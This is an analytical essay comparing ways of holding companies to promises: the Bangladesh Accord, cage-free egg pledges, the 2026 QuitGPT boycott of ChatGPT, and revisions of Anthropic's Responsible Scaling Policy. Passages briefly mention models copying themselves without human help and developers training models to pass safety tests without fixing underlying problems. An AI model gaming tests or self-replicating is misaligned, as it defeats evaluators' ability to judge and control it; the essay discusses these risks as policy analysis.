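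But by September 2016 the voluntary scheme had suspended more than twice as many factories as the Accord had, although it covered far fewer. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Alliance Highlights Remediation Progress, Worker Survey Findings in New Report* (2015) reported 662 active factories, compared with more than 1,600 in the Accord. The higher number of suspensions could mean that the Alliance was stricter, or that its brands gave up on struggling suppliers sooner, whereas Accord brands had promised to help pay for repairs and to keep ordering.

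### What happened to the factories

Both schemes reported that their factories had made most of the required repairs. FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer, says that the Accord had identified more than 122,000 safety violations by October 2018 and that factories had fixed about 90 per cent of them. The Alliance claimed in its last annual report that 93 per cent of repairs were complete, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* says that 428 Alliance factories had completed every major item in their first repair plans.

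Averages like these can hide serious problems, because a factory that has made nine out of ten repairs may still have an unsafe staircase. Using the two schemes' own data, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017) found that only 79 factories across both schemes had passed a final inspection after four years, about 3.5 per cent of those that had started repairs. The Accord's mandatory deadlines evidently didn't make repairs quick.

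Comparing 90 per cent with 93 per cent gives almost no evidence about whether a binding contract works better than a voluntary scheme. The two schemes used the same building standards and accepted each other's inspections in shared factories. The Alliance told Just Style that some of its factories made their repairs under the Accord, so both schemes could count the same repair as their own success. The brands also chose which scheme to join, and their suppliers may have differed from the start in size, money or the state of their buildings.

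The Accord probably also improved the Alliance. Donaghey and Reinecke found that the Alliance had to adopt some of the Accord's features to defend its credibility. For example, it set up a committee of local unions and, at the committee's request, added a rule against punishing workers. The committee could only advise, and the rule protected workers only when they faced serious and imminent danger. But without competition from the Accord, the Alliance might not have done even that much. Its 93 per cent is therefore poor evidence of what brands would have done if nobody had signed a binding contract.

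The Accord's published data also let outsiders check on Alliance members. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Dangerous delays on worker safety* compiled supplier lists for five Alliance brands from the brands' own disclosures and shipping records. It then used the Accord's reports to look up factories covered by both programs, because the Alliance did not publish enough detail.

*The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) credits the Accord with substantial improvements in safety, particularly compared with the main public reform of the period, the Sustainability Compact. This is some evidence that the Accord did more than the government would have done alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of the contract's legal force from the effects of the inspectors, the money or the number of brands involved.

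The clearest advantage of involving unions was that some workers took part in inspections. The Accord's staff trained union leaders and intervened when managers tried to keep them out. Donaghey and Reinecke regard this participation as a powerful way to strengthen the workers' position, though it happened in relatively few factories.

### Renewals and complaints

A contract binds a company only until it expires, so the unions have had to persuade the brands to sign again every few years. More than 190 brands signed a three-year successor in 2018. It was due to run out on 31 May 2021, but the parties extended it by three months while they negotiated, as Dazed reported. They announced a new agreement, the International Accord, on 25 August, six days before the extension ended. Another followed in 2023.

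In September 2026 the International Accord announced that it had a record 300 member brands, buying from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* reports that at the end of August the agreement in Bangladesh covered 1,759 factories and 2.8 million workers. Inspectors there had recorded almost 294,000 safety problems, and average progress on repairs was 81 per cent. Progress was higher in 2018, at 90 per cent, but the later figure covers many more problems.

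The 2023 agreement renews automatically for a second three-year term, and UNI Global Union's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023) said this secured the Accord's work until the end of the decade. But the framework relies on a separate agreement for each country, which contains the brands' duties there. Textalks reports that the one for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026 and that talks on renewal are still in preparation. If it lapses, the long-term framework won't help Bangladeshi workers much.

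Pakistan's agreement came up for renewal at the start of 2026, and four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated they would not sign again. IndustriALL called this "completely unacceptable". According to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord*, campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London. They no longer had a contract to enforce, so they returned to the kind of public pressure that had won the first Accord, but without a recent disaster to draw attention to it.

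Factory owners were the loudest critics, complaining that foreign buyers and unions made the rules while the owners did the repairs. The Accord had excluded them so that they could not obstruct it. After heavy criticism in Bangladesh, the steering committee agreed to meet the manufacturers' association twice a year, but did not give it a seat. An article on an LSE blog calls the Accord a "game-changer" that saved lives, but says that the lack of shared responsibility within the industry fuelled opposition.

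The RMG Sustainability Council, a national body controlled jointly by factory owners, brands and unions, has run the inspections in Bangladesh since June 2020. This addresses the complaint about foreign control but creates another risk, because owners now help oversee inspections of their own factories. The Daily Star's *Renewed calls for major brands to sign Accord* reports that the Clean Clothes Campaign promised to monitor whether the new operation still took real action against unsafe factories.

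Owners also said that brands demanded repairs without paying for them. The contract did oblige brands to make repairs affordable, and unions took two brands to arbitration partly over this duty. But only the unions could bring such a case. Factory owners had no rights under the contract, and an owner who complained that a brand's prices were too low risked losing its business. The imbalance has outlasted the first Accord. In Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain*, a factory owner facing a rise in the minimum wage in late 2026 says of the brands, "We cannot force them to pay more".

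### What may not carry over to AI

A trained engineer can see a cracked column or a locked fire exit, and can return later to check that the factory has fixed it. Testers can't inspect an AI model this way. They can try to make it behave dangerously, but if they fail, they may simply have tried the wrong things. Repairs are just as hard to confirm, because a developer can train a model to behave well in the tests without removing the underlying problem. In an AI contract, promises about the developer's conduct, such as giving testers seven days with each model, are easier to enforce than a promise that the model is safe.

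The Accord's inspectors also had a building code to work from. Two rival schemes disagreed about unions and legal liability but agreed on common standards based on the Bangladesh National Building Code. AI developers and their critics have no equivalent code, so the parties to an AI contract would have to write the standard themselves and would probably spend much of the negotiation arguing about it.

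Moreover, the brands promised to fix buildings they did not own. If a factory failed its inspection, a brand could buy shirts from another factory, and the owner of the failed one bore most of the loss. A developer that fails an inspection would have to delay its own product. A clothing brand is more like a large customer of AI companies, such as a bank or a government department. Several such customers could sign a contract with a safety group and promise to buy only from developers that pass outside inspections. The group would then not have to persuade the developers to sign. But Bangladesh has thousands of garment factories, while only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so customers might hesitate to drop one of them, especially if the others had also failed.

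Finally, the unions were still around when the brands broke their promises. They had members to answer to, money for lawyers and a reason to return for each renewal, even 13 years after the disaster. Many AI safety groups are young and depend on grants, so a developer might reasonably expect to outlast them. These groups could ask a union or consumer organisation to sign with them, so that another signatory could still enforce the contract if they ran out of money.

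## Customer pressure in cage-free egg campaigns and the 2026 ChatGPT boycott

Animal welfare groups have won promises from thousands of food companies without using a contract like the Bangladesh Accord. The companies publicly pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year. The groups then publish lists of which companies have kept their pledges, and may campaign against those that haven't. Some AI safety advocates want to copy this method. ChatGPT users put a looser kind of pressure on OpenAI in early 2026, when many deleted the app over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

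### How campaigners win a pledge

Campaigners usually target a large company, because it buys from many farms and its competitors may follow it. They first ask privately for a pledge to use only cage-free eggs by a fixed date. If the company refuses, they begin a public campaign of petitions, protests and bad publicity. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence on these campaigns, says that if a company keeps refusing, campaigners sometimes make more progress by pressuring its suppliers and business partners.

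Once the company publishes a dated pledge, the campaigners end the campaign and usually praise the company, sometimes in a joint press release. Each side gets something it wanted, as in the invented case, but the company can change its pledge at any time.

The campaigns seem to cause the pledges. According to Faunalytics, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge found in 2018 that many large companies had made pledges right after campaigns against them, and that pledges stopped when the campaigns paused. But campaigners tend to pick companies that are likely to give in, so some of these companies might have pledged eventually anyway.

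### How many companies kept their word

More than 2,750 companies had made cage-free pledges by August 2025, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2024. That figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups that run the campaigns.

Over 1,000 more pledges fell due in 2025, and many of those companies appear to have missed the deadline. Faunalytics cites data from Chicken Watch, a website that tracks the pledges, showing that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64 per cent of all pledges due by the end of 2025. Since they had fulfilled more than 90 per cent of the earlier ones, the rate for pledges due in 2025 must have been well below 64 per cent. Some companies may have met the deadline but not yet reported it. Even so, the earlier rate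 of 92 per cent was a poor guide to the 2025 results, perhaps because the companies that could switch most easily had chosen the earliest dates.

The groups count a pledge as fulfilled only when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, so a company that says nothing counts as not having fulfilled it. They can check an announcement against company reports, with a supplier or through an audit. The Humane League (2026), one of the main campaign groups, goes further. If a caterer doesn't report its progress, the group lists it as having "stepped back from prior commitments". This may be unfair to a few caterers, but a company that has kept its pledge can easily say so.

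Other features of the count make companies look better than they are. When Betts announced the 92 per cent figure on a forum, readers pointed out that it includes pledges fulfilled late and weights every company equally, however many eggs it buys. The equal weighting matters a lot. Faunalytics cites an estimate that 75 per cent of American hens would have had to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges, and only 46 per cent were. FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* describes a separate assessment of 149 global food businesses. Of those that use eggs, 69 per cent had pledged to go cage-free but only 18 per cent had completely switched.

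Still, 46 per cent is a big increase from 6 per cent in 2015. The pledges don't explain all of it, because ten US states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. But a study of 44 countries found that, after controlling for such laws, each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, equivalent to 3.5 points per hundred pledges.

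Companies have done much worse on a more complicated pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment, which sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space and slower-growing breeds. By February 2026, they had fulfilled 6 per cent of the commitments due by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent of the companies had reported no progress.

### Tracking and the threat of another campaign

Campaigners have no contract to enforce, so they rely on publicity. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) places Hershey and Campbell's in a "Hall of Fame" and places Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which had removed their pledges, stopped reporting and missed the 2025 deadline, in a "Hall of Shame". A company that falls behind can usually negotiate a new timetable. If it stalls, campaigners can repeat the tactics that won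 the pledge, now with a stronger case because the company has broken its word.

Someone has to tell shoppers when a store breaks a cage-free promise, since many don't keep track themselves. In one survey that Faunalytics cites, 56 per cent of egg buyers did not know whether their store had made such a promise. In another, 46 per cent of a US grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the chain broke one. People tend to overstate what they would do, so the chain would probably lose far fewer customers than that.

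The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize dropped its 2025 cage-free egg deadline, faced a campaign, and then promised to finish by 2032, seven years after the original date.

The threat also weakens when many companies break their pledges at once. The Chicken Watch figures imply that companies had failed to fulfil several hundred pledges by February 2026. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* asks supporters to write to only six companies, so any other company that had missed its deadline could reasonably hope to be left alone. This would be less of a problem for AI safety groups, because so few companies make the most capable models that one small organisation could watch them all.

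Some multinationals have kept their cage-free pledges in some regions and abandoned them in others. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, names ten companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By early November 2026, none had confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports 100 per cent in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 per cent, and it says it will end its worldwide commitment. A year earlier, the Open Wing Alliance had praised Unilever for its efforts, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in Europe and North America, and says that elsewhere it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability" of them.

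Cage-free eggs are harder to buy in much of Asia, which explains part of the gap. But companies may also have kept the promise where customers and campaigners could hurt them most. An AI developer could similarly test its public models thoroughly while relaxing the rules for models that only its own staff use.

Campaigners who want to stay on good terms with companies may also accept generous definitions of success. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, for reaching 100 per cent cage-free sourcing worldwide. In Asia, however, physical cage-free eggs made up only 62 per cent of that sourcing. The rest apparently came from credits, which let a company pay for cage-free farming without using the eggs itself.

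### Copying the campaigns for AI

Advocates of copying the campaigns argue that AI safety has expert researchers and street protesters but little in between. They want professional organisations that pick one company, ask for one specific change, and increase the pressure until the company makes it. They point out that similar tactics pushed Starbucks towards Fair Trade coffee and disrupted the supply of drugs for executions. Since AI safety groups tend to have money but little campaign experience, and animal groups the reverse, AI safety groups could pay animal groups to lend them campaigners.

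One difficulty, raised by a former cage-free campaigner, is that a food company knows roughly what giving in will cost. According to Faunalytics, cage-free housing costs American egg producers at least 8 to 19 per cent more than cages, and eggs are only one of a food company's ingredients. By contrast, an AI developer that delays a model might fall behind for good, so nobody can put an upper limit on how much it would lose. A campaign would have to threaten enormous losses to outweigh that risk.

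Advocates reply that small disruptions also harm a developer in a close race, so a modest campaign might hurt it more than it would hurt a food company. This argument seems right for demands that are easy to meet, such as publishing test results. It is less convincing for demands to slow down, because the race also makes those harder to accept.

Campaigners also need to know exactly what to ask for. "No eggs from caged hens" is a simple demand, but AI campaigners have no agreed standard for a safe model. Developers could partly solve this by committing to a standard that is set later, as some food companies did. When animal groups wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't yet know which breeds were best, some companies promised to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after further research. An AI developer could similarly promise to run whatever tests a named body publishes next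 year, though it would probably want a limit on how long the tests could take.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The boycott began before the Pentagon agreement. The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026) reports that a campaign called QuitGPT started in early February and urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of a tool based on OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. At that stage the organisers claimed about 17,000 pledges to cancel, and OpenAI had not responded publicly.

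On its website, QuitGPT said it wanted to "make an example of ChatGPT" and deter other executives from working with Trump, which is a punishment rather than an offer. But in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, a QuitGPT organiser set terms for ending the boycott. OpenAI's executives had to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and OpenAI had to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The boycott would end only when the demands were "met and verified".

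In the same month, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. If Anthropic refused, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, which would end its federal contracts and bar companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic. Anthropic refused on 26 February because it did not want Claude to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons. Late the next day, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified systems. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the contract at $200 million.

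The best evidence of how customers reacted comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Its article *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday 28 February. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on Friday and another 51 per cent on Saturday, when Claude became the top app in Apple's US store.

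These figures sound more dramatic than they are, because they compare one day with the next and Lee gives no totals. ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 13 per cent on Saturday, but they had risen by 14 per cent on Friday, so they were roughly back to Thursday's level. By Sunday the app had only 2 per cent fewer daily American users than a week earlier. On Monday, daily use worldwide rose by 3 per cent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could have doubled its audience by winning over fewer than 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users.

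QuitGPT's own numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. It claimed 1.5 million participants at the start of March, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), and soon afterwards more than 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the larger number includes people who only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. If all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its 900 million weekly users.

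It is unclear how long the shift lasted. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when Claude had topped Apple's chart for four days, and nobody seems to have published a count of cancelled subscriptions or returning users. In June, TechSpot published *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI may have permanently lost some American subscribers, but the boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing.

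### What OpenAI changed

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the Pentagon agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*). He said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to make clear that its AI should not be a tool for domestic surveillance of Americans. He added that, under the revised terms, intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on OpenAI's services.

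The timing suggests that the backlash probably got OpenAI to clarify its terms sooner, but there is no good way to tell how much the organised boycott contributed. The backlash also included some of OpenAI's own staff, who had signed the open letter backing Anthropic, and OpenAI may have been more afraid of losing researchers than subscribers. Many of the people who deleted the app had probably just read the news and never heard of QuitGPT.

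The changes also fell short of QuitGPT's demands because they did not address political donations. Brockman later backed out of a donation to Leading the Future, but apparently under pressure from OpenAI's staff.

Customers can't enforce the new terms either. The terms are part of a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon, and the two can change it without asking anyone else. Because the work is classified, ChatGPT users would probably never find out if the Pentagon broke the terms.

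### What Anthropic's new customers paid for

The people who switched to Claude were rewarding Anthropic for limits on military use that it had already set. There is no sign that it promised them anything in return, and it was even revising its safety policy in the same weeks. Legally, a customer who subscribes in March can't be paying for a refusal that Anthropic made in February.

The stance was at least expensive for Anthropic. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company had faced "potentially crippling policy responses". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, labeled it a supply-chain risk. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Accepting losses like these is stronger evidence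 of a company's sincerity than most published policies provide. Anthropic probably means what it says, but it could still change its mind.

Some customers may also have subscribed to Claude to keep their money out of war, though Anthropic had never promised to avoid military work. Futurism's *Humongous Numbers of People Are Uninstalling ChatGPT as Anti-OpenAI Sentiment Surges* mentions reports that the US military used Claude to help choose targets for missile strikes in Iran. If the reports are true, this use did not necessarily break Anthropic's limits, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans but allowed other military work.

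*Pathways to AGI* takes the surge in downloads as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may be more compatible than critics had assumed. A few days of downloads is weak evidence for that, but it does suggest that customers will sometimes reward a developer for restraint, which gives Anthropic some reason to keep its limits. Anthropic had no reason to offer a new commitment, though, because the customers were coming anyway. An organiser could still try to get one by asking Claude's subscribers to cancel their monthly renewals together unless Anthropic made a specific promise, such as publishing any change to its military terms 60 days in advance.

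### Why food companies were easier targets

QuitGPT's demand about donations was almost as clear as a cage-free pledge, and anyone could check large donations to political funds in public filings. Its demands about surveillance and weapons were much harder to verify, partly because their terms were undefined, as "meaningful human control" was in the KAIST boycott. Military secrecy made verification even harder. An egg supplier can tell campaigners what it sells to a supermarket, but a defence contractor usually can't discuss its work.

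Customers could leave ChatGPT more easily than most shoppers can change supermarkets, which helps people join a boycott but also makes it easier for them to return. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, Rutger Bregman writes that cancelling takes ten seconds and that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. One of his examples is the Nestlé boycott that began in 1977, but Egorov and Harstad credit the Nestlé boycotts with moving governments, not the company.

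At $20 a month, the usual price of a ChatGPT subscription, about 830,000 subscribers would have to leave for a year to cost OpenAI $200 million, the value of the Pentagon contract. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, three times that number, but most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. If one in twenty participants had been paying subscribers who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $30 million a year. A free user who leaves may save OpenAI money, although investors might worry about a shrinking audience.

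The government's influence extends beyond its own contract, because a supply-chain label can also drive away a developer's business customers if they want to keep working for the government. Few food companies have a customer that powerful. Consumers who want safety commitments from an AI developer will therefore probably do better with demands that the Pentagon has no reason to oppose, such as outside testing of the models that the public uses.

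## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise the company could revise

When customers moved to Claude in early 2026, much of Anthropic's reputation for caution came from its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, four days before Claude reached the top of Apple's chart, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

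### What the 2023 policy promised

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

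Each level required stronger safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it had to have experts test the model and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its models advanced faster than these safeguards, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

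The company planned to test each model whenever the computing power behind it (adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months after that to catch smaller improvements. It designed the tests to give a positive result early, when that computing power would still have to grow about sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a model tested positive and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, the company had to stop training. This plan was far more specific than KAIST's promise about weapons.

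The policy also stated in a footnote that if other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. It did allow for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, in which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

### Who could change it

Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but had to publish the new text before it took effect. The trustees couldn't veto changes, although their power to elect directors gave them some influence. In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. The comparison is generous, because an aircraft maker whose plane is about to fail the safety rules can't rewrite them, as Anthropic could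 with its own policy.

Outsiders could only complain if Anthropic changed the policy, because none of them, as far as anyone has shown, had a contract with the company that mentioned it. A recruit who turned down another job because of the policy would also have struggled in court, since Anthropic had stated in the policy that it would change over time.

California's SB 53 now gives some legal force to a developer's published framework, but Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document. The state may therefore find it hard to penalise Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

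Anthropic had amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times before 2026, according to the policy's change log. In October 2024, it decided that a model's ability to copy itself would trigger more testing but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it put its level 3 safeguards into use, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

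Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are persuasive. For example, it argued that widespread misuse was more likely to come from people tricking a model than from people obtaining a stolen copy. But when a company relaxes a requirement just as it has to comply, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or avoided an expense.

### What Anthropic gained from its safety promises

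Critics say Anthropic used the policy to recruit researchers who were worried about AI and to deflect criticism from those who joined. One Anthropic employee conceded that the policy played some part in recruiting, but thought that talk of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more.

The policy also brought Anthropic praise and influence. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the ideas behind them helped inform early AI policy. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish such frameworks. A company that has already written one has an advantage when legislators ask what the law should say.

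Anthropic did not promise to keep the policy in return for anyone's work, money or praise, and its supporters did not make their support conditional on it. Its first investors could not have been paying for the policy even informally, because they invested well before it existed.

Recruits probably had the best chance to get a more binding commitment. Safety researchers were scarce, and those who joined Anthropic had to sign a contract with the company in any case. A group of them could have asked for a clause that let them leave with all their promised shares if the company dropped its promise to pause. The board could still have changed the policy, but the company would then have owed those shares to any of these researchers who left, and they could have sued for them.

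### What early backers thought they had heard

Some early backers believed Anthropic had made them a different promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, spoke with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and came away believing the company was committed to not advancing the frontier. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, says he got a similar impression from talking to Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's for its safety research but release only its second-best, so as not to push its rivals to go faster. One critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which was also an early backer, understood the same thing.

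At first Anthropic behaved as if this were its policy. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but began releasing it to the public only after other companies' models had narrowed the gap. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was ahead of its rivals' models.

Anthropic employees have since said that holding back was never an explicit policy, though it may have described the company's priorities at the time. Both sides rely largely on memories of private conversations. Since several people came away with the same impression, Amodei probably said something close to what they describe. But he may have been describing a plan he was free to change, while his listeners heard a promise. Or he may have been deliberately vague, as some critics suspect, though the public evidence isn't enough to tell.

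These backers could have asked for the assurance in writing before they paid. A one-page letter could have specified which tests defined the frontier, how long Anthropic would wait after a rival's release, and what it would owe an investor if it didn't wait. Amodei might have refused to sign, but the backers would then have known how much weight to put on the conversation.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

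As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Outside experts read it the same way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

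The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the demanding standards are now in the second category. For example, once AI can do the work of a large team of top researchers, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even a government-backed team could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

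In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal is to keep central records of all its important AI development work and use AI to help search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model above a very high threshold of ability and leaves out important information.

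The new policy also lets Anthropic justify a dangerous model partly by arguing that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway, which the 2023 footnote ruled out. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees more power than they had over amendments to the policy, on which the board only had to consult them.

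Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a model as capable, it would wait until it could make a strong case that its own model was safe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards, it would wait until its own safeguards were as good.

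The first promise resembles the one in the invented case that the developer could drop without penalty whenever a rival was ahead, except that Anthropic has said in advance that it could do this. The second lapses if a single competitor is careless. Under both promises, Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is good enough. With several companies as close together as they were in 2026, neither promise seems likely to delay anything.

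### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said that its thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that they are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the result was still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. It is hard to persuade governments or rivals to act on evidence like this.

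The company also said that it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models reached those levels, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

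Anthropic's main argument for giving up the promise was that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before having to keep it.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it gave the trustees the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the threshold that makes outside review compulsory. A model would no longer cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect a sudden acceleration and has been hard to define, which is plausible. Even so, Anthropic itself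 decides when it must admit outside reviewers. The board could also revoke the trustees' new power by amending the policy again, though it would risk a dispute with the trustees, who elect most of its members.

### Karnofsky and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He says a pause by one company was never among his main goals. He wanted policies that made companies work harder on safety, gave legislators something to copy and built agreement about the risks.

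Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some of this. It got many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on stopping people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts they would otherwise have done this so well. But the higher levels set goals that nobody knew how to reach, and staff had little idea how to start. Anthropic might also have had to stop work for years if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure.

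He would prefer people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is wrong in itself. He thinks a company that binds itself years ahead in such a fast-changing field will often commit to the wrong thing. He also thinks that pausing alone in 2026 would have made Anthropic look deluded and encouraged its rivals.

The critics mainly object to what Anthropic let people believe about the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When another critic said it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, a senior Anthropic researcher replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused him of not having read them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression.

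The policy's text gave Anthropic some defence. It had always said that it could change, and its second version said that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without adequate ones. But that clause applied only when a rival had crossed first, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic might be the first to cross the threshold.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. Other critics go further and say its promises are now worth very little, so they advise judging the company by the decisions it makes. It did well by that measure two days after rewriting the policy, when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude.

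### Would Anthropic have kept the old promise?

A developer keeps a promise if breaking it would cost at least as much, in penalties and lost future support, as keeping it. The old policy carried no penalty, and a long pause would have been enormously expensive. Later in 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. At that valuation, a pause that reduced the company's value by only 1 per cent would have cost its owners almost $10 billion.

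The company could still have lost support over the rewrite, but the people who were angriest about it had mostly given theirs already, by joining the company or speaking well of it. The rewrite evidently didn't put off new investors, and the Pentagon dispute was bringing in large numbers of customers. The company's standing with AI safety researchers probably suffered, but it's hard to believe they could have withheld anything worth $10 billion.

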